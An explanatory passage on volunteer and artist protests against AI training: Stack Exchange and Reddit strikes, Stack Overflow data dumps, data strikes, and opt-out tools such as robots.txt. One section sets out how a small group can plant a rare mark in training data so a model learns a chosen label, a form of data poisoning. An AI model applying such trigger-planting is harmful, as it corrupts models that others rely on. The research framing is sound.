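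Users had doubts of this kind at the time. In comments collected in *Timeline for Moderation strike* (2023), one user asked for the chief executive's personal agreement, and another wrote that "the proof of the pudding is in the eating."

The strikers had won most of what they asked for. In polls on Discord, moderators voted 50 to 0 to end the strike, and other participants voted 130 to 7. The organizers called off the strike on August 7, after nine weeks, though they left each volunteer to decide whether to return.

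*Reshaping platform governmentality* (Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues, 2026) studied the strike through posts on the network's discussion sites. It argues that the moderators were defending an earlier balance of power, based on human moderation and community control of quality, rather than trying to overthrow the company's authority. The settlement terms fit that description. Moderators recovered a power they had held until May 29, though under stricter rules of evidence, and gained a right to be consulted, but they got no say over AI training. AI developers could still download the promised free data dump, like everyone else.

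### Reddit's moderators lost

A larger protest began on the discussion site Reddit a week after the Stack Exchange strike began. In April 2023 Reddit had announced that it would charge for its API, which had been free. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that Reddit's data was valuable and that the company did not need to give it away to some of the world's largest companies. AI developers had trained chatbots on Reddit posts, so the dispute was partly about training data. Reddit's users objected that the charges would force independent apps for reading and moderating the site to close; they were not protesting against AI training. The developer of one popular app, Apollo, estimated that the charges would come to $20 million a year and decided to close the app.

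On June 12 the moderators of more than 7,000 subreddits, the forums that make up Reddit, closed them to the public or restricted posting. The blackout was supposed to last 48 hours. Platformer's *Reddit doubles down* reported that more than 300 subreddits had then committed to continuing it indefinitely. It also quoted a staff memo in which Huffman predicted that "like all blowups on Reddit, this one will pass as well".

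Reddit warned moderators that it could replace them if they kept their forums closed, and it removed some. Several teams reopened their forums but kept protesting in other ways. For instance, r/Art, which had 22 million members, allowed only pictures of the comedian John Oliver. The charges took effect at the end of June, with exemptions for moderation tools and some non-commercial apps for disabled users. In July, Reddit took over r/malefashionadvice, whose members had been trying to move elsewhere.

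*The Civic Labor of Online Moderators* (Matias, 2016) describes an earlier Reddit blackout, in July 2015, in which more than 2,000 subreddits forced the company to meet their demands. In 2023 the protesters targeted a source of revenue while Reddit was considering a stock market listing, so giving in would have cost it far more. The Stack Exchange strikers wanted to continue their volunteer work under roughly the old rules, which would cost little to allow.

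The method of protest probably mattered too. A company can reopen a closed forum in moments, but if moderators stop working, it has to find replacements. Even Reddit had trouble replacing moderators. A moderator of r/AccidentalRenaissance, a forum for photographs that happen to look like Renaissance paintings, said that members of the old team had backgrounds in art history and that the forum's pictures had become "simply 'Not Renaissance'" without them.

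The blackout also hurt people outside Reddit. A Google executive admitted to staff that users were "not quite happy" with search results that relied on the closed forums. Reddit did not change course. It later sold AI developers access to its posts, and in September 2026 announced that it would close its public API that November.

### Why it came to a strike

In *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, Wu and colleagues argue that AI was not the original cause of the conflict. They searched Meta Stack Exchange, the network's policy forum, for discussions of the strike between June 2023 and September 2024. They sorted 2,070 messages into themes, drawn from 15 threads that each had at least ten votes and one comment. They then held 14 interviews between August 2024 and April 2025 to check and extend their findings.

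People kept returning to the company's dismissal of Monica Cellio, a well-known moderator, in September 2019. The company gave no warning and never made its reasons clear to the community. An employee then told a reporter that Cellio had broken the code of conduct. Several moderators resigned. The company apologized and reached a legal settlement with Cellio in December, and in February 2020 other moderators prepared to strike. *Why I’m signing the Stack Overflow strike letter* credits Teresa Dietrich, a newly hired executive, with preventing that strike by agreeing to consult moderators on new rules. Dietrich left in April 2023. The company laid off about a tenth of its staff on May 10 and issued the disputed instructions less than three weeks later.

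Interviewees had other old complaints: vague company announcements, years of neglect of the moderators' tools, and a proposal to let people vote without first earning reputation, which contributors saw as a threat to the ranking of answers. One former moderator told the researchers that if the AI problem had come up in 2015, "I don't think a strike would have occurred". This is a guess made after years of disappointment, but the near-strike of 2020 supports the general point, because it concerned the same lack of consultation and had nothing to do with AI.

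Wu and colleagues explain the breakdown with a theory by the economist Albert Hirschman. Members who are unhappy with an organization can leave it, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Loyal members put up with more and complain for longer before they leave. Complaints carry more weight if the members could plausibly leave. Hirschman placed strikes on the border between voice and exit. The theory fits Stack Exchange's moderators well, because they had complained for years and had no equally good site to move to, so they withdrew their work but kept their accounts.

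The study shows how committed volunteers saw the conflict better than it establishes what caused it. The researchers contacted 195 people, partly through the strikers' own Discord server, and interviewed 14. Thirteen had been active for at least five years, and none was a current employee. The researchers also chose popular threads from a forum for people who already follow policy, so casual users and the company's present managers hardly appear. Interviewees were looking back a year or more, and by then the 2019 dismissal had become a standard part of the story; one had learned of the dismissal only from posts about the strike.

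### Codidact and TopAnswers

Some volunteers left Stack Exchange, and most of those who looked for a similar site went to Codidact, a question-and-answer network that former Stack Exchange users had begun building after the 2019 dismissal. A non-profit runs it, and users help decide how it develops. Some people had used both networks for years and gave up Stack Exchange only in 2023, adding "moved to Codidact" to their old usernames. Others chose TopAnswers, a similar but smaller site, or put their effort into their own blogs.

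Wu and colleagues give no count of how many contributors moved, but their interviewees did not describe a mass departure. One said that communities fragment rather than migrate. Codidact's developers were volunteers with jobs, working in different time zones, and one interviewee called its interface "quite outdated". The Stack Exchange licence would have allowed Codidact to copy millions of old answers, but its volunteers didn't have the capacity to import them on a large scale. Many contributors stayed on Stack Exchange, where the readers and experts were.

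This weakened the volunteers' position in later disputes, since the company could see that most of them had no comparable site to move to. Wu and colleagues recommend that platforms make leaving easier by letting communities take their data with them, arguing that a company will listen more carefully to people who can leave. This would help communities, but a company that profits from having no serious rival has little reason to do it.

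Friction continued after the agreement. In *How to fix Stack Overflow* (April 2024), one of the site's 27 elected moderators complained of a long series of badly thought-out changes made since the company overruled the community on AI answers. The moderator, who was still serving, wrote in the subtitle that a fix was "probably not going to happen".

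## Deleting answers and the dispute over Stack Overflow's data

On May 6, 2024, nine months after the moderators' strike ended, Stack Overflow and OpenAI announced a partnership. OpenAI would receive the site's questions and answers through OverflowAPI, a subscription service, and use them to improve its models. Stack Overflow would use OpenAI's models in its AI products. In OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* (2024), the companies also promised "attribution to the Stack Overflow community within ChatGPT".

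Some contributors tried to remove or overwrite their answers. "I'm just going to delete/deface my answers one by one," one wrote in reply to the announcement, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*. Ben, a designer at Epic Games, replaced his highest-rated answers with a protest message. TechRadar's *Stack Overflow bans users for altering answers to protest OpenAI deal* reported that the original text was back within an hour and that Stack Overflow suspended his account for seven days. Other users overwrote their answers with gibberish or changed their usernames to say that they no longer fed AI.

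### Why the site kept the answers

Stack Overflow users can edit their own posts and delete some of them, but they cannot delete an answer that the asker has accepted. The site keeps every earlier version of a post, so moderators can quickly undo a protest edit with what they call a rollback.

One user published a warning email that appeared to come from the company and said that posts "become part of the collective efforts of others" who have contributed to the same content. ITPro could not confirm that the email was genuine, but according to The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024), the moderators also considered posts part of a collective work and allowed deletion only in exceptional cases. Most of Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators had joined the strike the summer before, so they probably didn't enforce the rule out of loyalty to the company.

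There is a good case for stopping authors from deleting their answers, because other people may have corrected an answer, commented on it or linked to it from their own code. If the author deletes it, the next programmer with the same problem loses the solution, while an AI developer with an older copy still has it. But the rule also means that contributors who dislike what the company does with their work can only stop writing. Under the site's terms, they licensed all their posts to the company "perpetually and irrevocably" before anyone was selling answers to chatbot developers.

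### How many people objected

*Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) follows the reaction to Stack Overflow's AI plans from April 2023 to July 2025, focusing on four company posts on the network's policy forum. A post's net score is its upvotes minus its downvotes.

| Announcement | Views | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 developer survey | 13,306 | −131 |
| ChatGPT API integration | 23,820 | −216 |
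| Google partnership | 25,520 | −459 |
| OpenAI partnership | 56,117 | −1,065 |

Users need 15 reputation points to upvote and 125 to downvote, so more people could upvote the OpenAI deal than downvote it, but it still scored far worse than the others.

The four announcements drew 328 comments, answers and related questions. The researchers closely read 81 of these, all by users with more than 1,000 reputation points, who make up about 9% of active users. They sorted the posts into five themes: attribution, compensation, autonomy, trust and representation. They also rated the attitudes by hand and checked the ratings with software. Reactions were 98% negative on attribution and 99% negative on compensation. One comment, "We are literally curating Google's data set for free", had a net score of 107. Another, from someone who felt "violated, cheated upon, betrayed, and exploited", had a net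 score of 460.

These percentages describe established users who cared enough to comment on a policy forum. Someone who wrote three good answers in 2014 and never came back has as much at stake in each answer but would not appear in the sample. Even most people who opened the OpenAI announcement did not vote; its net score of −1,065 is less than 2% of its 56,117 views. Scholtz and colleagues accept that they cannot draw causal conclusions about the whole platform.

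The researchers also do not say how many people deleted or defaced answers. They found a spike in moderator rollbacks around the time of the OpenAI announcement and suggest that it "could indicate" the protest's impact. That seems likely, but a count of rollbacks does not separate protest edits from ordinary bad ones, and one person can cause dozens of rollbacks.

The only public estimate of the number of protesters comes from Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar. In ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* (July 2024), he put them in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users. The company had a reason to give a low number, but it also knew whom it had suspended. The comparison with 100 million users is less fair, because most of them only read the site.

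### Does the licence already allow training?

The CC BY-SA licence on Stack Exchange posts permits reuse "for any purpose, even commercially", as DevClass pointed out during the strike, so the company may sell them too. The licence therefore gives contributors little basis for objecting to the OpenAI deal itself. They have a stronger argument over whether OpenAI meets the licence's conditions on credit and sharing.

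These conditions mostly apply when somebody shares the material or an adaptation of it. A contributor wrote in *Timeline for Announcing a change to the data-dump process* that nobody has to redistribute the data, but anyone who does must use the same licence. A developer can argue that a chatbot which answers in its own words shares neither the posts nor an adaptation. A contributor can reply that the model is an adaptation because the developer made it from the posts. On that view, the developer would have to credit the authors and release the model under CC BY-SA, which would let competitors use it for free.

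In an internal message from June 2023, Beaudette, Stack Overflow's vice president of community, wrote that AI developers were using the data in ways that "violate the spirit (if not the letter)" of the licence. The message appears in *The data dump diversion*, a blog post by a former employee who thought that no court had tested these licensing questions. Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of Stack Overflow, wanted Creative Commons to deal with AI in a new version of the licence. The dispute would become irrelevant if American courts ruled that training is fair use, because developers would not need the licence and could ignore its conditions.

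Stack Overflow's *Stack Exchange CC Data Now Hosted by the Internet Archive* (2014) asked people who reused posts to say that they came from the network, link to the original question or answer, and show the authors' names. This is easy for a blogger who copies one answer, but hard even for an AI developer who wants to give credit, because nobody can reliably trace a language model's reply to particular posts.

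A chatbot that searches the web while answering is better able to credit its sources, because it retrieves pages and can link to them. The former employee noted that Bing and other chatbots were already doing this in 2023. OpenAI's promise of attribution makes sense for these answers. But OpenAI promised to credit the "community", whereas the 2014 rules asked for the names of individual authors, and a link does not credit all the people whose posts helped to train the model.

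The company tended to treat money as a substitute for credit. When contributors asked about its plan to charge AI developers, Beaudette replied that they were being denied "rightful attribution" and should at least benefit financially. The former employee objected that credit and payment were separate, because the licence entitles authors to credit while the payments would go to the company. Better technology for tracing a model's answers to their sources might help contributors make their case, but it would not force anyone to pay. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point even about publishers, who have little bargaining power if developers can do without a licence.

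### The right to erasure

Some protesters cited the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This right lets people ask an organization to erase their personal data, with exceptions. A website's terms of service cannot cancel it, though one user feared that Stack Overflow's had. It is less clear whether a technical answer, such as one about sorting a list in Python, counts as personal data.

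The author's name is certainly personal data, and an answer linked to that name may be too. Stack Overflow can argue that removing the name is enough, because what remains is a technical explanation, such as how to sort a list. That argument is weaker if the answer mentions the author's employer or health. The company could also rely on the exception in data protection law for freedom of expression and information. No court seems to have settled how these rules apply to programming answers.

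A protester who removes their name from an answer also gives up the credit that the licence promises, and the answer stays on the site. Deleting a whole account has a similar result, but it may also have kept the person's answers out of later official downloads, unlike overwriting them. In *Questions tagged data-dump*, a user reported that answers by people who had deleted their accounts were still on the website but missing from the data dump. A crawler could still collect those answers from the web pages.

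### People who wanted the data to stay open

Many contributors were angry with the company for the opposite reason, because they had written their answers for anyone to use and feared that it would restrict access to them. The strikers argued in June 2023 that people had posted "with the understanding that it would be freely distributed to anyone seeking knowledge". A contributor called curious wrote that the data dump was one of the main reasons for still taking part. The same contributor quoted Joel Spolsky, the site's other co-founder, as saying of the expropriation of community content, "We created Stack Overflow to be against it."

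The view that knowledge should be open to all is hard to reconcile with the deletions. Anyone who holds it must accept that OpenAI is included or explain why it should not be. The usual reply was that OpenAI should follow the same conditions as everyone else.

### The data dump goes behind a login

Stack Exchange had published its data dump every three months for years. On March 28, 2023, Chandrasekar told a database engineer to switch off the upload to the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of websites and files. The engineer, who posts as AMtwo, later published part of their conversation. Chandrasekar asked who was downloading the data, and AMtwo replied that nobody really knew, because the Internet Archive did not require a login. AMtwo also warned that users would notice a missing dump and said the community team should be ready to explain it. The company laid AMtwo off on May 10,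 before anyone had told users about the change.

They noticed on June 7, two days into the strike. Jody Bailey, the chief technology officer, said the company had stopped the dump to keep AI developers from misusing the data, "until we could put guardrails in place". The strikers added the dump to their demands, and engineering employees also pushed for its return. Beaudette said the company had only meant to pause it. The dump was back by June 14.

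Stopping the dump would have done little to hinder AI developers. The former employee pointed out that ChatGPT's knowledge at the time ended in September 2021, a year and a half before the company switched off the upload. Developers could train newer models on older dumps that people were sharing over BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer system with no central server to shut down. They could also scrape the website.

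The company tried again a year later. On July 12, 2024, it announced that it would stop uploading the data to the Internet Archive and that users would have to log in and download it from their settings page, one site at a time. AMtwo objected that the plan restricted commercial use, which CC BY-SA allows, and that the company was ending the old system before the new one was ready. According to heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*, the company revised its explanation two weeks later. Before downloading, users now had to confirm that the file was for their own use and "for projects that do not include training a large language model". If they passed it on for such training, the company could refuse them future downloads.

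Critics said that this broke the licence, which forbids adding restrictions. The company may have revised the wording to avoid that objection. In the new version it does not claim that training on the posts is illegal or threaten to sue, and CC BY-SA does not oblige it to keep supplying anyone with new files. But this also makes the promise weak, because somebody who breaks it risks only losing access to future downloads, and people who get a copy from somebody else never made the promise. More than a year later, a user was still asking whether the company had ever refused anybody.

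Meanwhile, the company kept selling AI developers access to its data. Stack Overflow's *Ongoing community data protection* explained that the company would provide more data to developers who gave something back and less to those who did not, while researchers would keep their existing access. It also complained that some AI companies were disguising themselves as cloud providers to access the sites. Volunteers were not persuaded, and *Save the data dump* accused the company of "protecting their revenue at great cost to the community".

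In the same post, the company says that partners who lose access to the data must retrain their models without it. If the contracts do require this and are enforced, Stack Overflow can have answers removed from models as well as from its site, which Ben and the other protesters could not do.

### Copies the company cannot recall

AMtwo predicted that the dump would end up on the Internet Archive whether or not the company put it there, and it soon did. Volunteers download each new release, combine the files and publish them as an unofficial replacement. One of these, Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025), is a 91.6 GB collection that people can also download and share by BitTorrent. *Save the data dump* asked supporters to keep such copies online, help with the code and join Codidact, the rival site run by a nonprofit.

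In August 2025, volunteers found that the company had put made-up posts into the official files, and traced the practice back to the June 2025 dump. The fake posts seem to have been watermarks, meant to show where a leaked copy came from. Supplying false data to people who might train on it is also a form of data poisoning, a tactic artists were already using against AI developers. The former employee had suggested something similar in 2023, but doubted that such a marker would survive in a language model.

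One user compared the full files of several smaller sites and found no tampering beyond the added posts. The discovery still damaged trust, and in *Timeline for Fabricated data in posts.xml for multiple/all data dumps*, users discussed how anyone could detect a few altered answers among millions. The volunteers now publish a list of known fakes so people can filter them out. When they uploaded the December 2025 release, they had not found any fakes in it.

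Researchers who need clean data can do this filtering, and so can AI developers. In 2026 the user raj2708 published *stackexchange-all*, a version of the March 2026 dump arranged as instructions and responses, the usual format for training a chatbot. The data came from the Internet Archive, where downloaders do not have to promise anything. At one point the dataset had 1,386 downloads in a month.

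Some people keep copies to preserve the site's answers, not to train models. In *We should probably start taking backups of Stack Overflow*, Mendhak described loading the site's data into a database and building a small search tool, in case the company shut the site down. The compressed file was about 70 GB, small enough for an ordinary laptop. Mendhak argued that chatbots can't replace the archive, because nobody can check what a chatbot says without the original answers.

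### How much can a data strike remove?

Researchers were calling the protesters' tactic a "data strike" well before ChatGPT. In a data strike, people withhold or delete data together to pressure a company that depends on it. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated one against software that recommends films. They took a million ratings by 6,040 people, removed the ratings of a randomly chosen group, and trained the software on the rest. They then tested how many of the films that people really liked appeared at the top of their recommendations.

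With all the data, the software found 77.4% of those films. Ranking films by average rating, with no personal recommendations, found about 76%. When 30% of users went on strike, the software found 76.7%, which removed half the benefit of personal recommendations. On a collection 20 times larger, a strike by the same share of users removed 37% of that benefit.

Most of that second loss fell on the strikers, who kept using the service after it no longer had data on their tastes. People who had not joined the strike lost 25.4% of the benefit in the small collection but only 4.2% in the large one, because many of the remaining users there had tastes similar to the strikers'. The loss to non-strikers is the better guide for language models, since a programmer who deletes their Stack Overflow answers gets the same replies from ChatGPT as everyone else. A strike can therefore work only by making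 the model worse for everyone, which becomes harder as the amount of data grows.

Suppose that moderators had let the May 2024 deletions stand, and that 1,000 people, more than the company's estimate, had each deleted 100 posts. Stack Overflow had about 59 million questions and answers, so they would have removed

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 100}{59{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0017 = 0.17\%$$

Removing 30%, as in the simulation, would have required 177,000 people to delete 100 posts each. Stack Exchange is also only a small part of a model's training data. It made up 2% of the training mix for Meta's LLaMA, so removing 0.17% of that share would remove 0.0034% of the mix.

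Even those posts would have been available to anyone in the company's last unrestricted dump, which it had uploaded to the Internet Archive in April 2024, a month before the protest.

A strike can do more damage if the strikers have something in common. When Vincent and colleagues removed the ratings of half the women, results fell about four times as much for the remaining women as for other users. On Stack Overflow, the few dozen people who understand an obscure programming library might leave a real gap if they all withheld their answers. They would have to do so before anyone copied the answers, which in practice means not posting them.

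*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) separates withholding new data from deleting old data because deletion works only as far as the law makes companies retrain or delete models that have already learned from the data. Stack Overflow contributors had no order requiring this, but there is a precedent in the United States, where in 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made a company delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

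### Changing data instead of deleting it

A small group may achieve more by altering its data according to a common plan. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studied how large such a group has to be. Its main example is a freelancing platform whose software labels résumés with skills. The group puts an unusual mark in its members' résumés and gives those résumés a particular label, so that the software will learn to associate the mark with the label.

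If the group supplies a share $\alpha$ of the data, the software learns from the mixture

$$\mathcal{P} = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}^* + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{P}_0$$

where $\mathcal{P}^*$ is the altered data and $\mathcal{P}_0$ is everyone's ordinary data. The group's success, $S(\alpha)$, is the chance that the trained software $f$ gives the chosen label $y^*$ to a new résumé $x$ after somebody adds the mark, written $g(x)$:

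$$S(\alpha) = \Pr\{f(g(x)) = y^*\}$$

The smallest $\alpha$ that reaches a chosen level of success is the group's critical mass. It depends on how rare the mark is. Let $\xi$ be the share of ordinary résumés that already look like marked ones. For software that makes the best possible use of its data, a simplified form of the result is

$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi$$

The altered résumés all have the same label, and only ordinary résumés with the mark can counteract their effect. If those are rare, a very small group can succeed. For example, if one ordinary résumé in 100,000 has the mark, the group can be sure of 99% success with about 0.1% of the data.

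Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 real résumés, training a language model more than 2,000 times. The group succeeded nearly every time with fewer than 100 altered résumés. If members could change only the text, not the label, they needed a few hundred. Better-trained models were easier to influence, so a company is unlikely to solve the problem with more training.

In a collection of 59 million posts, 0.1% is 59,000, which 590 people could supply by altering 100 posts each. That is fewer people than in the deletion example, and their effect would be predictable. But the result is about software that assigns labels, and it may not hold for a chatbot trained on many other sources. The group would also control only how a model responds to one unusual mark. Contributors who wanted credit or payment would still need a way to use that control to put pressure on OpenAI.

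This would also be hard to do on Stack Overflow. Freelancers control their own résumés, but anyone can see a change to an answer, and moderators can reverse it. A mark subtle enough to escape notice might survive, and so might wrong code, but wrong code would hurt the programmers who copied it.

Groups also have to agree on what to do. In the experiments for *Sync or Sink* (2025), members who carried out the plan inconsistently could cut a group's success from 100% to just under 60%, and a small, disciplined group sometimes did better than one twice its size. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that a group's success could fall from nearly 100% to almost 25% when a second group was pursuing its own aims with the same model. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*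 that real campaigns tend to be split up in this way. The Stack Overflow protesters of May 2024 do not seem to have had a common plan. Some deleted their answers, some wrote protest messages over them, and at least one filled a post with the letter h.

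## Opting out through tags, registries and crawler rules

Opting out lets artists keep their work online for clients to see while asking AI developers not to train on it, whereas deleting an answer from a question-and-answer site also takes it away from readers. Artists gained many ways to opt out after 2022, but most work only if a developer checks for the request and obeys it.

### A registry of refusals

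In September 2022 Spawning, a startup whose founders include the musician Holly Herndon, opened a search site called "Have I Been Trained?". Artists could enter a name or upload a picture and see matching entries from LAION-5B, the catalogue used to train Stable Diffusion. They could then mark the entries they wanted to keep out of future training. Spawning put these in a registry, which developers could compare with their own lists before training a model.

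Stability AI promised in December 2022 to exclude works listed in an opt-out registry from the training data for Stable Diffusion 3. By March 2023 the registry held about 80 million pictures, many of which art and photo platforms had submitted in bulk. Even if all of them had been in LAION-5B, they would have made up only 1.4% of it.

LAION identified each picture by its web address, so a copy of the dragon painting on a fan's blog was a separate entry that the illustrator had to find and mark. Early on, Spawning did not check that people owned the pictures they marked. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024, it did not publish a list of the training pictures, so artists could not check whether it had left theirs out. Earlier versions came out before the company promised to leave out marked pictures, and people could keep using them.

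### A label on the page

DeviantArt created the NoAI tag in November 2022, and ArtStation adopted it a month later. To apply the tag, a site adds a line to a page's code with the terms "noai", which covers all content, and "noimageai", which covers images. On an art platform, the company writes this code, so artists can use the tag only if the company offers it.

A developer can easily miss the opt-out tag. The LAION-5B dataset has no column for it, and people who train on the dataset download the images without opening the web pages where artists placed the tag.

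Few other websites adopted the tag. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues found "noai" on 17 of the 10,000 most popular web domains and "noimageai" on 16. Most of these domains are not art sites, so the count is weak evidence of how many artists used the tag. But such low adoption gave developers little reason to build software that looked for it.

The tag also leaves the status of untagged work unclear. ArtStation told users in 2022 that by leaving it off they were "neither allowing nor disallowing" AI training. A developer who removed only the tagged pictures would keep all the untagged ones.

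### Three lines in a text file

With robots.txt, a site owner can address particular crawlers. It is a plain text file at the top level of a website, and the convention dates from 1994, when the main worry was crawlers overloading servers. These three lines ask two crawlers to skip a whole site:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI, and CCBot is Common Crawl's crawler. The slash stands for every page on the site. A compliant crawler downloads this file first, looks for its own name and follows the rule listed there. The example does not mention Google's search crawler, so that crawler can still crawl the site.

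A site owner has to know the crawlers' names to write rules for them. Liu and colleagues used a list of 24 names connected with AI, some of which do not belong to crawlers. Google's ordinary crawler gathers pages for both search and AI. An owner who wants to stay in search results but out of AI training has to write a rule for "Google-Extended", a label Google created for this purpose. Google still collects the pages and decides what the label covers.

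*terms.txt* (2026) points out that robots.txt also gives site owners no way to name a price or to check that a visitor calling itself GPTBot really comes from OpenAI. The paper proposes a system of consent and payment to fill these gaps.

Site owners began adding such rules in large numbers after OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early count, examined the websites behind several widely used text collections. In April 2023, almost none of the text in those collections came from sites that restricted AI crawlers. A year later, according to the summary in *terms.txt*, the share was more than 5% overall and more than a quarter for text from the most actively maintained sites. Liu and colleagues later estimated that the software used for this count misread about one robots.txt file in ten. It tended to overlook rules, so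 the true shares were probably somewhat higher. The developers have since corrected the software.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) gives newer figures for the million most popular websites, from August and September 2025. The share that disallowed a crawler from the entire site was 10.6% for GPTBot, 9.5% for CCBot, 9.1% for Anthropic's ClaudeBot and 8.9% for Google-Extended. Among the thousand most popular sites, 25.2% disallowed GPTBot. These are shares of websites rather than of text, so comparing them with Longpre's count cannot establish whether restrictions had grown. About 4% of the million sites also disallowed Google's search crawler, which suggests that some owners were keeping out crawlers in general.

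Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, between August 2023 and October 2024. Many of these sites, including stackoverflow.com, belonged to companies that had signed deals with OpenAI. These companies had used robots.txt to withhold their pages until somebody paid. The contributors who wrote Stack Overflow's answers had no say in the site's robots.txt rules.

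### What artists could do with it

Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 people who share their art online. About two thirds called themselves professional artists, and 87% earned money from their art. More than 97% wanted some way to keep AI crawlers off their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, 75% of that group said they were likely to use it, although 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. One artist asked why companies that ignored copyright would obey "a polite notice on a website".

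The researchers found these artists through professional networks and asked them to pass the survey on, so people already worried about AI were probably overrepresented. About six in ten respondents used Glaze, a picture-altering program that two of the researchers helped develop. Among less worried artists, even fewer would probably have known about robots.txt.

Of 38 respondents who knew about the file and had their own websites, 27 had never used it there, most often because they didn't know how. Nine had no control over the file.

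To see how typical this was, the researchers examined 1,182 artists' websites listed by two American organizations, the Concept Art Association and the Animation Union. More than three quarters ran on one of eight hosting services, and the choice of service largely settled whether a site disallowed AI crawlers. Four of the eight show how much this varied:

| Host | Share of artists' sites | What the artist can change | Sites disallowing AI crawlers |
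|---|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | 20.7% | One on/off setting | 17% |
| ArtStation | 20.4% | Nothing | 0% |
| Wix (paid) | 9.3% | The whole file | 0% |
| Carbonmade | 1.5% | Nothing | 100% |

Carbonmade disallowed GPTBot and CCBot on every customer's site without asking. Squarespace offered a single button to block AI crawlers, and 49 of 293 artists had used it. Nobody on the paid version of Wix had edited their robots.txt file, perhaps because the editing page was so confusing that even the researchers struggled with it. ArtStation relied on its NoAI tag and on puzzles that block bots.

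In the survey, 75% of artists said they would opt out, while 17% of the artists on Squarespace did. These were different groups of artists, so the gap is only a rough guide to how many people fail to act on their wishes. Still, the table suggests that a host's default affects far more artists than a setting they have to find. Squarespace also oversold its button, promising customers that "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", when it only added rules to robots.txt.

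### Which crawlers obeyed

To test whether crawlers follow the rules, Liu and colleagues built two small websites with robots.txt files. One file disallowed all crawlers, and the other disallowed AI crawlers by name. Between September 2024 and March 2025, nine AI crawlers visited, and seven obeyed: one each from Amazon, Apple, Common Crawl, Anthropic and Meta, and two from OpenAI. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, downloaded the file but ignored it. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, visited once without reading the file, but obeyed when the researchers prompted it to visit.

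The large companies' training crawlers therefore behaved better than most of the surveyed artists expected. Smaller services did much worse. The researchers also tested 23 outside crawlers that work behind apps in ChatGPT's store, and 20 of them never checked robots.txt.

A test like this can only cover crawlers that identify themselves, so it would miss one that posed as an ordinary visitor's browser. Hutiri and colleagues cite research that found that bots obeyed less often as the rules became stricter, and that some posed as other bots that faced fewer restrictions.

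Even if crawlers obey a site's rules, the copies already in Common Crawl's archives are unaffected, although Common Crawl says it hides pages from its public search tools when a publisher asks for removal.

### Refusing to serve the page

A site can also refuse to send its pages to a crawler. Its server checks each visitor's declared name, network address or behaviour and returns an error or a puzzle to suspected AI crawlers. Few artists could set this up themselves. In 2024 Cloudflare, whose servers relay traffic between many websites and their visitors, began offering this blocking as a one-click option.

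Liu and colleagues found that Cloudflare's option to block AI crawlers stopped 17 of them. Cloudflare did not publish the list, so the researchers worked it out by trial. In October 2024, only 107 of 1,875 popular sites on Cloudflare had switched the option on. By July 2025, more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

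Of the 10,000 most popular sites, 1,433 (14%) refused requests made under two crawler names associated with Anthropic. Only 35 of those sites also named both crawlers in robots.txt, so counts based on that file miss most of this group.

A server can block crawlers that ignore requests to stay away, as long as it can recognize them. Blocking is less useful against Google and Apple, which use the same crawlers for search and AI. A portfolio site that blocked them would disappear from search results, where an art director might have found the artist. Site owners therefore still have to serve their pages to these companies and rely on asking them not to use the pages for training.

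### Cara

Thousands of artists joined the portfolio site Cara in 2024 to escape Meta's AI plans. The photographer Zhang Jingna founded the site and runs it with volunteers. It used nearly all of these protections, including NoAI tags, crawler rules in robots.txt, anti-bot software and terms of service that banned scraping. People still scraped it three times in nine days in August 2026.

The first scraper, who went by the name Heft, took more than 12 million images. Heft announced this in a Reddit forum for supporters of AI art and said it had cost less than $10, according to PetaPixel's *Tech Bro Scrapes Anti-AI Photo App Cara, Then Gloats About It* (2026). The traffic cost Zhang Jingna "a few thousand dollars" in server fees, Nanda reported in *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (2026).

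Heft had thought it was acceptable to take the images, but apologized and deleted them after seeing how upset the artists were. By then somebody else had copied the idea, with no experience and using generative AI to do the job. *作品進AI資料集後，創作者怎麼找*, a Taiwanese news report by 林承志 (2026), describes the result as a list of about nine million image addresses. The list appeared on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face declined to remove it because it held only links to public pictures, the same form in which LAION had published its catalogue. On August 22 a third scraper took about 123,000 images along with users' names, locations and posts.

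Users of the Reddit forum disagreed about the first scrape. AsiaOne's *Singapore photographer devastated after 12 million images on anti-AI art platform scraped* (2026) quotes some who called Heft a hero and others who found the scrape disrespectful to artists who had clearly refused. One user argued that Cara had given its users a false sense of security, because "if you can see an image on the internet, bots can see it too". Zhang Jingna replied to similar comments that a weak door is not an invitation to break in.

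Individuals scraped Cara, at least one of them partly for fun, so the scrapes do not show that the big AI companies ignored its tags. Voluntary rules are least likely to deter such people, who have no legal department or public reputation to worry about, and AI tools have made scraping easy enough for a beginner. Anyone can then train on the pictures they collect, including a company whose own crawler did not scrape the site.

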